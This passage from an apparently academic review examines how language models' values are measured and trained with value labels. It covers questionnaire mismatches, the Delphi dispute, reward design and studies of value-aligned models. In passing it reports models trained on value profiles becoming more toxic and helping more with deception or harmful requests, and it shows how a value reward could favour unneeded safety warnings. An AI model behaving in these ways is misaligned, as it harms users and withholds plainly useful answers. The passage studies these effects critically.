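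The original benchmark tests a model by asking how similar each reply is to its "own thoughts", which is still a questionnaire. Song and colleagues instead calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply when given the query. They then ranked the ten values by these probabilities and compared the rankings with the models' questionnaire answers:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
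|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Reply probabilities and 40-item questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Reply probabilities and 21-item questionnaire | 0.28 |

For the 40-item questionnaire, the match ranged from −0.08 for one model to 0.72 for another. This is partly because questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure. When the researchers reworded the items to hide this, the models' answers became less consistent. Telling a model to play a person from a certain demographic group shifted its questionnaire answers in realistic ways, but did not shift its reply probabilities in the same way.

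The study shows that a model's questionnaire scores are a poor guide to which replies it favours. It doesn't show what the models would write freely, because the replies were fixed in advance and some of their value labels are accidental. The comparison with people is uneven, since people rated the replies while the models' scores came from probabilities. Having the same models rate the replies too would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in method.

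Work on other traits has had similar results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality don't match their behaviour in practical tasks, and recommends tests that resemble real use.

### Allowing "it depends" and making models do the work

The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices can depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap (2026)* compares models' abstract preferences among 16 values with their choices in scenarios. When models could answer neutrally on the abstract questions, the resulting ranking matched their forced choices in scenarios much better, because it excluded weak preferences. When they could also decline to choose in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between the abstract ranking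 and the scenario choices fell to around zero or below.

A model's answer of "depends" may reflect missing information rather than evasion, because short scenarios often leave out facts needed to decide. If researchers force a choice, they turn this uncertainty into an apparent preference and record it as a value.

In *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)*, from August, twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks, such as two questions from the website Quora, and then had to perform the one they picked. This is closer to real conduct than choosing between sentences about imaginary families. But nobody knows whether answering a dull question leaves a model any worse off, so the stakes are hard to compare with a volunteer's £20. The models had similar preferences, with professional, scientific and technical work at the top and real estate at the bottom. These preferences concern kinds of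 work, and preferring science to real estate could reflect many different values or none.

Models now often work as agents on long tasks, where a choice can have effects outside the conversation. According to *Agent-ValueBench (2026)*, a benchmark released in May, researchers have hardly begun to study values in this setting.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also study how people use a model in real conversations instead of inventing situations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's model, Claude, during one week of February 2025. Claude filtered out those that mostly concerned facts, leaving 308,210, and then listed the values it had expressed in its replies, describing each in one to four words. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only aggregated results.

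The method found 3,307 different values, which a clustering program and the researchers arranged in a hierarchy. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Other values were unusually common in particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, often when the user was trying to get harmful content.

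Short questionnaires could hardly have produced such a varied list, and the conversations contain real requests with the user's own details. But the study defines a value as any consideration that appears to guide a response, which is much broader than Schwartz's definition. In a published example from another collection of chats, a user asks for shorter product titles and gets them. For this exchange, the labelling prompt yields "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", while a stricter prompt for explicitly stated values yields "none". Since doing what the user asked is enough to count as valuing helpfulness, it isn't surprising that helpfulness came first.

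The wording of the prompt also affected how often Claude found values expressed by users. It found them in 45% of conversations when asked for explicitly stated values, and in 64% when asked to include strongly implied ones. The prompt for Claude's own values also included implied ones, so we can't tell from this study whether Claude expresses more values than the people it talks to.

Claude labelled its own conversations, and Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased towards finding the qualities its training emphasised. Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and said the list of Claude's values matched their own judgement in 98.8% of cases. They saw the list while deciding, as in the approval checks on other machine-made labels, but they also had to think of values themselves and check that the list covered them. The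 researchers did not measure agreement between reviewers, and labels from another company's model would have been a useful comparison.

The reviewers also had trouble deciding whose values they were looking at. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" describes the prayer and perhaps the user, but probably not Claude. Actor-agnostic labels have the same problem, but here it occurs even though the prompt names the actor.

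An observational study of this kind can show which considerations a labeller finds in ordinary use and how often, but not why they appear, because the request, the user and the topic all change together. If Claude mentions boundaries mainly in relationship advice, that could reflect a stable priority that only relationships bring out, or the usual vocabulary of such advice. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one detail of a request at a time, which is the advantage defenders of artificial dilemmas have in mind.

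### What short scenarios leave out

Researchers have tested some of the missing elements, but often several at once.

| Missing element | Evidence from people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | FeldmanHall and colleagues and Bostyn and colleagues compared real and imagined choices | *AI Revealed Preferences* makes models do the chosen task, with unclear stakes |
| A detailed or familiar setting | Changed answers in the studies by FeldmanHall and colleagues and Gold and colleagues | Present in the Reddit and chatbot queries, but not tested separately |
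| History between the people involved | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Other parties and their reactions | Volunteers met the person receiving shocks, but felt a sample shock as well | Not tested separately |
| Partial answers or refusal to choose | Differed between the written and laboratory versions, but not tested separately | *Mind the Gap* found a large effect |
| Asking for more facts | Not tested | Not tested beyond the option of answering "depends" |

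Background that a scenario leaves out could easily reverse a person's choice. Suppose a scenario asks whether to lend a brother £500. Someone who cares a lot about family might say yes, but refuse if the brother had spent the last three loans on gambling. Labelling that refusal as low benevolence would be wrong, because refusing may be the caring choice. The Reddit posts used by Huang, Qin and colleagues often include such background, but nobody has compared answers to the same posts with and without it.

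The chance to request details may matter even more for language models, since an assistant can normally get them from a user before giving advice. A researcher could prepare the facts behind each scenario and let the model request them before choosing. If the model requested details about earlier loans and then changed its answer, its first answer would have been a guess about the missing facts rather than evidence of how it ranks benevolence.

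## Arguments over treating value labels as ground truth

When a label is treated as ground truth, a program that gives any other answer is marked wrong. For example, if someone's refusal to lend money to a brother who gambles is labelled low benevolence, a program that reads the refusal as caring loses a point. Critics object to this on four grounds: a label may not measure the value it names, people's judgements may not settle what a model ought to do, a text may have no single correct label, and a list of values designed for questionnaires may not suit text.

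### Whether a label measures the value it names

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists infer them from behaviour such as test answers. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct and argue that matching an outside standard isn't enough to validate a test of it, because the standard may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist treats a patient's counting the dots in a test drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the psychiatrist usually agree, they probably pick up something in common, but that is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's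 rating as the correct answer.

Annotators are in much the same position as the psychiatrist. They infer a value from a few words, and several may agree because they all rely on the same misleading sign. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the harm that a consistent but wrong measure can do. US health providers use software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these programs predict a patient's future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Two accountants would agree almost perfectly on the costs. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. Only 18% of the patients one program picked for extra care were Black.

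*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common reply that a measure is good enough if it correlates well with human labels, because a third factor can produce the whole correlation. For example, annotators and a program might both mark nearly every article about defence as security. If topic correlated at 0.84 with both the program's scores and the human labels, the scores and labels would correlate at about 0.7 (0.84 × 0.84) even if they had nothing else in common.

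Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, often agreement between annotators. Only one showed a convincing match with an independent measure of the same concept, and none ruled out that its measure reflected something else, such as topic or style. The papers compute their measures from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), so the counts don't apply directly to value labels. But the makers of value datasets likewise report agreement routinely and rarely compare labels with the writers' own values.

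In their demonstration, Li and colleagues test a program that scores comments for gratitude. Features that they call "topic" account for 78% of the variation in its scores, which they see as a sign of contamination. But these features come from word frequencies, and the clearest examples of gratitude include "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". Words like "thanks" express gratitude itself, so the test would be more convincing if the topic features left them out.

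Their other proposal is more useful for value labels. It compares a text's score with the score of a rewritten version that keeps the topic but removes the concept:

$$\hat{C} = f(\text{original text}) - f(\text{neutral rewrite})$$

A program might score the sentence about the minister who banned the march "to keep the streets safe" at 0.8 for security. If the score is still 0.7 without the stated reason, the program is mostly responding to ministers, marches and bans. If it falls to 0.1, the program is responding to the appeal to safety. Researchers could also ask human annotators to label both versions.

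The best reply to the validity argument comes from Cronbach and Meehl themselves. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and they replaced touch as the standard. People likewise first accepted intelligence tests because they matched teachers' judgements, and later trusted the tests over the teachers when the two disagreed. A fallible human label can therefore be a legitimate starting point for a better measure.

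This argument is a good reason to collect value labels, but not to treat them as ground truth. The thermometer could improve on touch only because researchers had melting points and other regularities to check it against. A benchmark that scores programs only against annotators can't detect such an improvement, because a program that corrected the annotators' mistakes would lose points. For value labels, the closest equivalent to a melting point is a known difference between groups, such as the high scores of ecological parties for universalism (nature) in ValuesML. Similar evidence for individuals is much weaker.

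The comparison measure also has to be sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against others that nobody has properly validated can create "a false sense of security". Ye and colleagues compared their scores for blogs with a dictionary's scores, but for this reason even a strong correlation would have meant little. The problem also affects labels from language models, which can repeat the same mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as judges.

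A value label that is poor evidence of a writer's priorities may still be good evidence of the text's appeal. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Undesirable biases in NLP* that researchers may be able to reuse parts of an invalid measure for a different concept, whereas an unreliable measure needs better indicators of the same concept. The validity argument therefore counts against using labels as ground truth without specifying what they measure.

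Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues more radically that judging verbal statements doesn't measure the phenomena they describe, even if the results are useful for prediction. If this is right, the objection also applies to Schwartz's questionnaires, and so undermines every comparison between text scores and survey scores. It would affect labels for the text's appeal least, because they describe the wording itself.

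### Whether people's judgements settle what a model should do

Even a perfectly valid record of what people think would not settle what a model should do. This gap is central to a dispute over Delphi, the program whose visitors supplied the situations in ValuePrism. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, and people soon found absurd verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Users also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

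Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that better verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. They developed the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), and its main steps are:

1. A model trained on situations and people's judgements of them can at best reproduce what a particular population would have said at a particular time.
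2. An output such as "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever the model's makers intended.
3. A description of people's views can include conflicting judgements, but a moral verdict can't endorse them all.
4. Averaging the judgements doesn't resolve the conflict, because ethics develops through debate and through dissent from accepted views.

They conclude that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy". Step 4 is persuasive because majorities have been badly wrong. A model trained on American opinion in the 1950s would have condemned interracial marriage and been scored as accurate for doing so.

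Talat and colleagues also criticise how the project obtained its gold labels. Three crowdworkers judged whether each model-written verdict was plausible, and the majority decided the label. If 60% of people would find a verdict plausible, a majority of three people chosen at random would still reject it about 35% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who answered. The workers also judged a verdict they had been shown rather than giving their own, as in most checks on machine-made value labels.

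*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defends training a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from Social-Chem-101, the corpus that also supplied ValueNet's scenarios. It argues that learning from examples copes better than fixed rules when two rules conflict, as in lying to protect a loved one's feelings, and leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. The researchers released the judgements "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness" of them, and acknowledge that most came from educated white Americans.

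Jiang and colleagues draw their main philosophical support from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule common judgements, while firm judgements can lead us to revise a principle. This mutual adjustment is called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the judgements, and they experiment with adding top-down principles.

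Declining to endorse the data doesn't answer step 2, because a user who reads "it's wrong" sees a verdict, not a survey result. But Talat and colleagues go too far in saying that any model of this kind must be prescriptive. A program could report that about 60% of US crowdworkers would call an act wrong, a description the user can reject. Delphi's makers have moved partly in this direction. In 2021 they wanted to assess whether models could "make moral decisions", whereas the 2025 paper describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants. Delphi matches crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, which is good evidence that it predicts their judgements but no evidence that the labels are morally right.

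Reflective equilibrium is a better answer to step 4 because it lets people reject a majority view. But it means giving up the idea of ground truth. If people can reject a label because it conflicts with a principle, the label is evidence to weigh and no longer the standard for judging the model.

This argument applies less to value labels than to Delphi's verdicts. "This sentence appeals to security" describes the sentence without prescribing an action, so researchers can use the label to study newspapers without taking a moral position. The problem arises when a developer rewards a model for expressing security. To get from "this reply expresses benevolence" to "the model should give this reply", the developer must also assume that benevolence should come first in this case. The main datasets can't justify that assumption, because their labels don't rank one value above another.

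Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni make a related argument in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022). They hold that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical, and suggest talking about values instead, because values always belong to someone and researchers then have to say whose they mean. The new vocabulary helps only if researchers do say this, and ValueNet, the argument datasets and ValuesML all use the word "values" without recording whose they are.

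### Whether a text has one correct label

Perspectivism starts from the fact that readers bring different knowledge and backgrounds to a text. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) reports broad agreement among specialists in text analysis that a text has no single meaning for a researcher to find. On this view, a majority label is just the reading of the largest group of annotators, and using it as ground truth teaches a model to treat every other reading as a mistake.

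The obvious reply is that some readings *are* mistakes. An annotator who overlooks the word "banned" and records that the minister served the marchers' freedom hasn't offered a perspective on the sentence. Which answers can be wrong depends on what the label is supposed to report:

| What the label reports | Could all the annotators be wrong? | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The text's appeal | Only if they differ from the readers who matter | The responses of those readers |
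| The writer's priority | Yes | The writer's own ranking and conduct |
| The actor's motive | Yes | Evidence about the actor |
| The event's effect | Yes | What happened afterwards |
| The annotator's attitude | No, apart from slips | Asking the same annotators again |

Perspectivism is therefore most convincing when labels measure the text's appeal, since the same wording can appeal to readers in different ways, or the annotator's own attitude. It is unconvincing when they measure the writer's priorities, because if ten annotators make ten different guesses about how a writer ranks security, at least nine are wrong.

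Where several readings are possible, researchers still need a way to tell them apart from errors. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) makes a useful distinction between disagreement about what a task means and disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it. Similarly, two annotators may disagree about what "security" covers, or agree on that but disagree about whether a sentence fits. The dataset's makers can settle the first kind of disagreement by choosing a definition, but that won't settle the second kind, where both readings may be reasonable.

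One way to separate mistakes from real differences in perspective would be to give annotators the definition, the full text and the reasons for both answers, without saying which answer was more popular, and let them reconsider. Annotators who had missed a word or misunderstood a category should usually change their answers, while those with a different perspective should keep theirs and give a reason that points to something in the text. For the post about a football player thanking a teacher, both caring and achievement would probably remain, but annotators should drop "benevolence" for kindness to a stranger if the dataset follows Schwartz's definition. Some people give in too easily and others defend any answer they have given, so a second group could judge the reasons without knowing who gave them.

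Recording the full spread of answers gives a realistic picture of disagreement only with far more raters per text. If three of six raters see humility in a post, the share of the whole population who would see it could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The spread may also differ between populations, such as US crowdworkers and readers in Kenya or Japan. A developer who wants a model to act on the labels still has to decide whose readings count.

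These are good reasons to be careful with the spread of answers, but not to discard it, because nobody can recover the individual answers from a majority label. If a dataset keeps the individual answers, anyone can still compute a majority label later.

### Whether a list made for questionnaires suits text

Schwartz's values summarise differences between people. Tradition and conformity are neighbours on the value circle because people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. This doesn't mean that the two appear in the same sentences, or that a reader can tell them apart. A list of values that works very well for comparing people could therefore work poorly for sorting text into categories.

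Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, propose building a new list of values for each subject. Their method, Axies, starts from a large collection of opinions. They tried it on about 59,000 comments from Dutch citizens about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and about 3,200 about local energy policy. Three annotators each read opinions one at a time and write down a name and keywords for any value they find. To avoid repetition, a program picks the opinion least similar to those the group has already seen and to the values the annotator has already listed. After about 70 minutes, the three meet for roughly two hours to merge their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values.

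Two groups produced a list for each subject. The COVID-19 lists include mental health and economic security, while the energy lists include landscape preservation and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues then had 72 crowdworkers label opinions with either an Axies list or Schwartz's ten values. The workers applied the Axies values more often and agreed on them significantly more, although agreement was low for every list.

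Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the new lists capture values better. Almost any reader will label a complaint that wind turbines spoil the view as "landscape preservation", but that label is close to a description of the topic. Other entries, such as "inevitability" and "technical reliability", hardly look like guiding principles in a person's life. The workers also found Schwartz's values significantly clearer than the energy values.

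The evidence that different groups arrive at similar lists is weaker still. Liscio and colleagues measured the overlap between two values by the opinions that received each label:

$$J(v_1, v_2) = \frac{|O_1 \cap O_2|}{|O_1 \cup O_2|}$$

Here $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the sets of opinions labelled with each value. If ten opinions have the first label, eight have the second and six have both, the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. The researchers call two lists consistent if every value in one has an overlap above zero with some value in the other. A single shared opinion would be enough, which in this example would give an overlap of 1/17, or about 0.06. Schwartz's ten values pass the same test against three of the four Axies lists, and only conformity fails against the fourth. Some matches between groups are clearly sensible, such as "economic prosperity" with "economic security", but this test can't show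 that the method is reliable.

Axies also leaves annotators to infer what the writers care about. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman instead ask people directly. They treat a value as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews someone about a particular case, such as how a chatbot should advise a woman considering an abortion, and turns the answers into a short "values card". If a participant says they would pay attention to whether she feels safe enough to speak honestly, the card records that and not just "benevolence". Other participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would be a gain in wisdom for that case, and their judgements form a "moral graph".

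This approach has two advantages over labelling text. The person who holds the value helps to describe it, which largely settles whose value it is. Participants also compare values and judge which one *should* guide the answer. This addresses the gap between description and prescription but doesn't close it, because a majority can be wrong about what is wise.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but like other approval checks, it is weak evidence that the cards are accurate. A proper test would need to check whether the cards predict what the same people pay attention to in a later choice.

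The best defence of a shared list is that it lets researchers compare values across texts and people. They can't use a list built for Dutch energy policy to tell whether Dutch and Nigerian newspapers appeal to different values, and a million personal values cards would be hard to compare. Liscio and colleagues accept that general values reveal broad tendencies, such as openness to immigration. The same ten categories also let researchers connect a text to decades of surveys.

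Researchers can't count on this advantage until they show that a label works the same way across languages and kinds of text. Annotators may apply "security" differently from one language or kind of text to another, and Borenstein and colleagues' scores for Reddit communities mostly failed to match national surveys. A shared list of values can also narrow what researchers look for. Subramonian and colleagues note that a popular benchmark can change how a field understands a task, as arguably happened when one dataset led researchers to treat question answering as a form of reading comprehension.

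A dataset can keep both specific and general categories by recording the specific value first and then assigning it to a general category, much as Kiesel and colleagues grouped 54 values into 20 categories. Researchers studying mental health during lockdown would use the specific labels, and those comparing countries would use the general ones. The grouping needs a separate check because a bad grouping distorts the general category, as when "have a comfortable life" became the most common value grouped under personal security.

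## What happens when models are trained on value labels

Developers can use value labels in alignment to reward a model for text that expresses certain values, or to train it towards a target profile of values. They can also label existing training data to audit which values it already encourages.

### A reward for staying in character

Qiu and colleagues tested ValueNet as a reward on Persona-Chat, a collection of about 10,900 conversations between speakers with invented personas. Each persona has a profile of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski". The chatbot receives its profile and the conversation so far, and generates the next reply.

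The researchers first trained chatbots to imitate the conversations. They then alternated this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A value model trained on ValueNet gave every profile sentence and every reply ten scores, one per basic value. An algorithm then matched each reply to the profile sentence with the most similar scores:

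$$r_t = \max_i \; V(p_i)\cdot V(x_t)$$

$V(p_i)$ stands for the ten scores of profile sentence *i*, and $V(x_t)$ for those of reply *t*. The dot means multiplying the two scores for each value and adding up the results, which the researchers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If all the matches are positive, the total reward is:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t r_t^{\,\gamma_t}$$

$N$ is the number of profile sentences, and $\gamma_t$ is one plus the number of replies matched to the same sentence as reply *t*. The exponent discourages repetition. Three replies with a match of 0.8 add 0.64 each if they match different sentences, but only about 0.41 each if they all match the same one. (For negative matches, the published formula gives a penalty of 100 for a slight mismatch of −0.1 and only about 1.2 for −0.9, which is presumably a mistake.)

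The table compares each chatbot before and after adding the reward. The first measure is how often the model ranked the real next reply above the alternatives. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns the real reply a higher probability. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the real one.

| Chatbot and profiles | Real reply ranked first | Perplexity | F1 |
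|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original wording | 14.5% → 16.4% | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74 → 18.76 |
| GPT-2, reworded | 10.3% → 12.2% | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29 → 17.88 |
| DialoGPT, original wording | 20.2% → 21.0% | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16 → 20.22 |
| DialoGPT, reworded | 15.8% → 18.8% | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08 → 19.79 |

Qiu and colleagues report gains on every measure, but GPT-2's F1 score fell on the reworded profiles. Most of the gains are larger than the variation between training runs.

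However, a better dialogue score doesn't show that the chatbot has better values. All three measures compare the chatbot's output with what one speaker happened to say next. A persona who likes skiing will often talk about it, so a reward for staying on the profile's topics might have improved the scores as much.

The reward is also higher for replies that are consistent with the persona, whatever the persona's values. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a reply that violates benevolence counts as a good match for a profile sentence that also violates it. A chatbot playing a cruel character would therefore be rewarded for cruel replies. That may be right for fiction, but it doesn't improve the chatbot's values.

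### What a reward for public safety would teach

Suppose a developer wants a model to care about public safety and gives it a point whenever a detector finds the value "have a safe country" in a reply. Here is how three replies about night-time police patrols would score:

| Reply | Presence only | With direction | With direction and actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the patrols, so that everyone can walk home safely." | 1 | +1 | Model: +1 |
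| "Only cowards need a policeman to walk them home." | 1 | −1 | Model: −1 |
| "The senator joked that only cowards need patrols." | 1 | −1 | Senator: −1; model: 0 |

If the reward depends only on whether a value is present in the text, the model gets the same reward for mocking public safety as for defending it. A detector trained on the argument datasets could easily score both the same, because the labels don't record whether the text supports or opposes the value.

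In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) rewarded replies for expressing a value. They used four preference datasets, in which each request comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one. A language model listed the values in every reply. For each of 15 values, such as empathy and privacy, the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one reply expressed it. If that reply was the rejected one, they made it the preferred one, so that training always favoured the value.

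Arora and colleagues report that they had to swap the preferred and rejected replies in about 52% of the pairs. For empathy, they swapped 35,352 of 66,509 pairs, so more than half of the empathy pairs trained models to prefer a reply that a person or a model had originally judged worse. The labels were also doubtful for some values. When people checked samples, they found violence in 99% of the replies labelled with it, but empathy in only 38% of those labelled with empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from a chatbot and mark it only when it stands out.

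Rewarding one value also changed other behaviour. Models trained for justice often expressed fairness too, and training for any of the 15 values made models more inclined to validate the user. Models refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy, honesty or legality. They refused less often after training for violence or deception, and even less often after training for creativity.

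Training may not be the main cause of these side effects, because the researchers measured them in models that were also instructed to express the value. In the five models that had already learned to follow instructions, training alone raised the share of replies expressing the target value from about 3% to about 4%. The instruction alone raised it to between 16% and 54%.

Adding direction to the reward fixes the problem of mockery, but it also penalises the third reply in the table, where the model only reports what a senator said. A model trained this way might learn to leave out or soften opinions hostile to safety, even when a user asks for them. Naming the actor fixes that second problem, because the developer can then reward only the position the model itself takes.

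Neither addition settles how much weight safety should get. In the case of the minister and the march, suppose that one reply recommends a ban and another recommends letting the march go ahead. The first serves safety (+1) and violates freedom (−1), and the second does the reverse. With weights $w_s$ for safety and $w_f$ for freedom, the rewards are:

$$R_{\text{ban}} = w_s - w_f \qquad R_{\text{march}} = w_f - w_s$$

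The ban scores higher whenever $w_s$ is larger than $w_f$, but the labels don't rank the two values or record the size of the effect. A bomb threat and a small risk of scuffles would both count as −1 for safety, so a model with fixed weights would recommend banning both marches or neither.

### Training towards a profile of values

A target profile is one way to supply the missing weights. Yao and colleagues proposed this for Value FULCRA, which scores answers +1, −1 or 0 on each of the ten basic values. The developer lists the desired values as ten numbers, called a target vector, and training brings the scores of the model's answers closer to that target. The target could come from a group such as sociologists, from a national survey or from one user's questionnaire. The 2023 version of the study describes the method but doesn't report training a model with it.

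The paper does report evaluators, programs that could provide the scores during training. The best one agreed with 83% of the dataset's labels overall. Its accuracy was about 94% for hedonism and stimulation, which rarely come up in the data, so the correct label is usually 0. For benevolence its accuracy was only 63%, so a model trained with this evaluator would often receive the wrong score on that value.

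Matching every answer to a general profile can also reward content the user doesn't need. Suppose the target is +1 for security and +0.5 for self-direction, and a user asks how to boil an egg. A plain answer scores 0 on both values, which puts it about 1.12 from the target. Adding a warning about hot water raises the security score to +1 and cuts the distance to 0.5. Training would therefore favour the warning whether or not the user needed it.

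BaseAlign, an algorithm for training models towards such a target, avoids this problem by ignoring any value on which an answer scores between −0.3 and 0.3. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) removed that rule, among other changes, and produced a more harmless but slightly less helpful model. Unneeded caution could explain this result, but so could the other changes. The same study derived a target from human preference data that closely matched BaseAlign's, which had come from a rule of thumb. The match suggests that both targets reflect similar preferences, but it doesn't show that a model should have them.

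An average can hide differences between a model's answers, just as it can between annotators' ratings. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that a model could answer the same question differently when asked again. It concludes that a model's values form a distribution rather than a fixed point. A model that supports security half the time and opposes it half the time has an average of 0, the same as a model that never mentions it.

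*Model vs. User* (2026) points out that training on value data fixes a model's value profile in advance, although users differ and no single profile is correct. Some researchers therefore adjust the model while it is running. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) adjusts it for Schwartz's ten values by changing its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) instead trains models on ratings from value surveys, not labelled text, and tests whether the effect carries over to new survey questions and to behaviour. The behavioural test matters more, since models' questionnaire answers have been a poor guide to which replies they favour.

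Steering a model through its activations may make it generally obedient instead of teaching it a particular value. In the VIAS study, Mittal and colleagues first built a steering vector for each of 21 organisational values by comparing answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated them. The vectors were nearly identical, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 in their published example (1 would mean the same direction). The researchers concluded that the vectors captured compliance in general.

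When they instead changed one value at a time, the similarities in the example fell to between 0.09 and 0.45, though this still didn't give them independent control over each value. Combined with a prompt listing the relevant values, the new vectors raised the share of scenarios in which a model followed all of them:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4% | 69.6% |
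| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.5% | 72.6% |

The language model that judged these results had also selected the examples used to build the vectors. When two people judged 248 cases, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25), so it's often unclear what following a value would look like.

### Harms in value-aligned models

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, tested whether training a model towards a value profile makes it less safe. They trained a separate version of Llama 2 (7B) on each of 154 profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with the highest score for one value or one wider group of values and the lowest score for everything else. The other 140 came from European Social Survey respondents, with ten chosen for their similarity to each extreme profile.

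The first stage of training taught the model to produce arguments from Touché23-ValueEval that fitted a target value profile, and the second taught it to rate its agreement with statements about values. On a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely than models given the profile only in their prompt (an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.108). This is expected because the second stage closely resembled the questionnaire.

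Choi and colleagues compared these models with versions of Llama 2 trained on other data. In one test, they gave each model 3,000 toxic sentence openings and collected ten continuations of each. In the other, they used 17,700 openings that disparage a social group.

| Training data | At least one toxic continuation in ten | Negative portrayals of the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
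| Dolly (instructions) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Samsum (dialogue summaries) | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| None, with a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Touché23-ValueEval (average of 154 models) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The value-aligned models were clearly the most toxic, although the model trained on summaries portrayed groups negatively more often than they did. The training arguments weren't toxic themselves, as only five of more than 8,000 had a toxicity score above 50%.

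Choi and colleagues conclude that the models write according to their values, and that some values lead to harm. But the higher toxicity could also come from training on short arguments about contentious issues, regardless of the profile. None of the comparison models was trained on the same arguments without a profile. Models with the profile only in their prompt were hardly more toxic than the original, which suggests that training on the arguments raised the toxicity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those models also matched their profiles less closely.

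The researchers next looked for links between each value and particular harms, using 1,030 harmful requests in 25 categories. Models that prioritised hedonism were more likely to help with requests about sexual content and physical harm. Those that prioritised power produced more hate speech but were less willing to help with violence or deception. Unexpectedly, models that prioritised universalism helped more with deception.

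Choi and colleagues explain many of the links with findings from psychology, such as studies connecting hedonism with delinquency. But ten values and 25 categories make 250 possible links, and about a dozen would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. Their explanations are also flexible. For universalism, they suggest that the model may have deceived for the greater good.

According to the paper, a model trained to prioritise power would learn to oppose violence because arguments labelled with power in the training data often say that violence must be prevented. The arguments labelled with stimulation include a debate about entrapment in which both sides are strict towards criminals, and models that prioritised stimulation were less willing to help with illegal activity. In both cases, the models seem to have learned positions from arguments that happened to carry a label, and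 people who rank power or stimulation high may not hold those positions.

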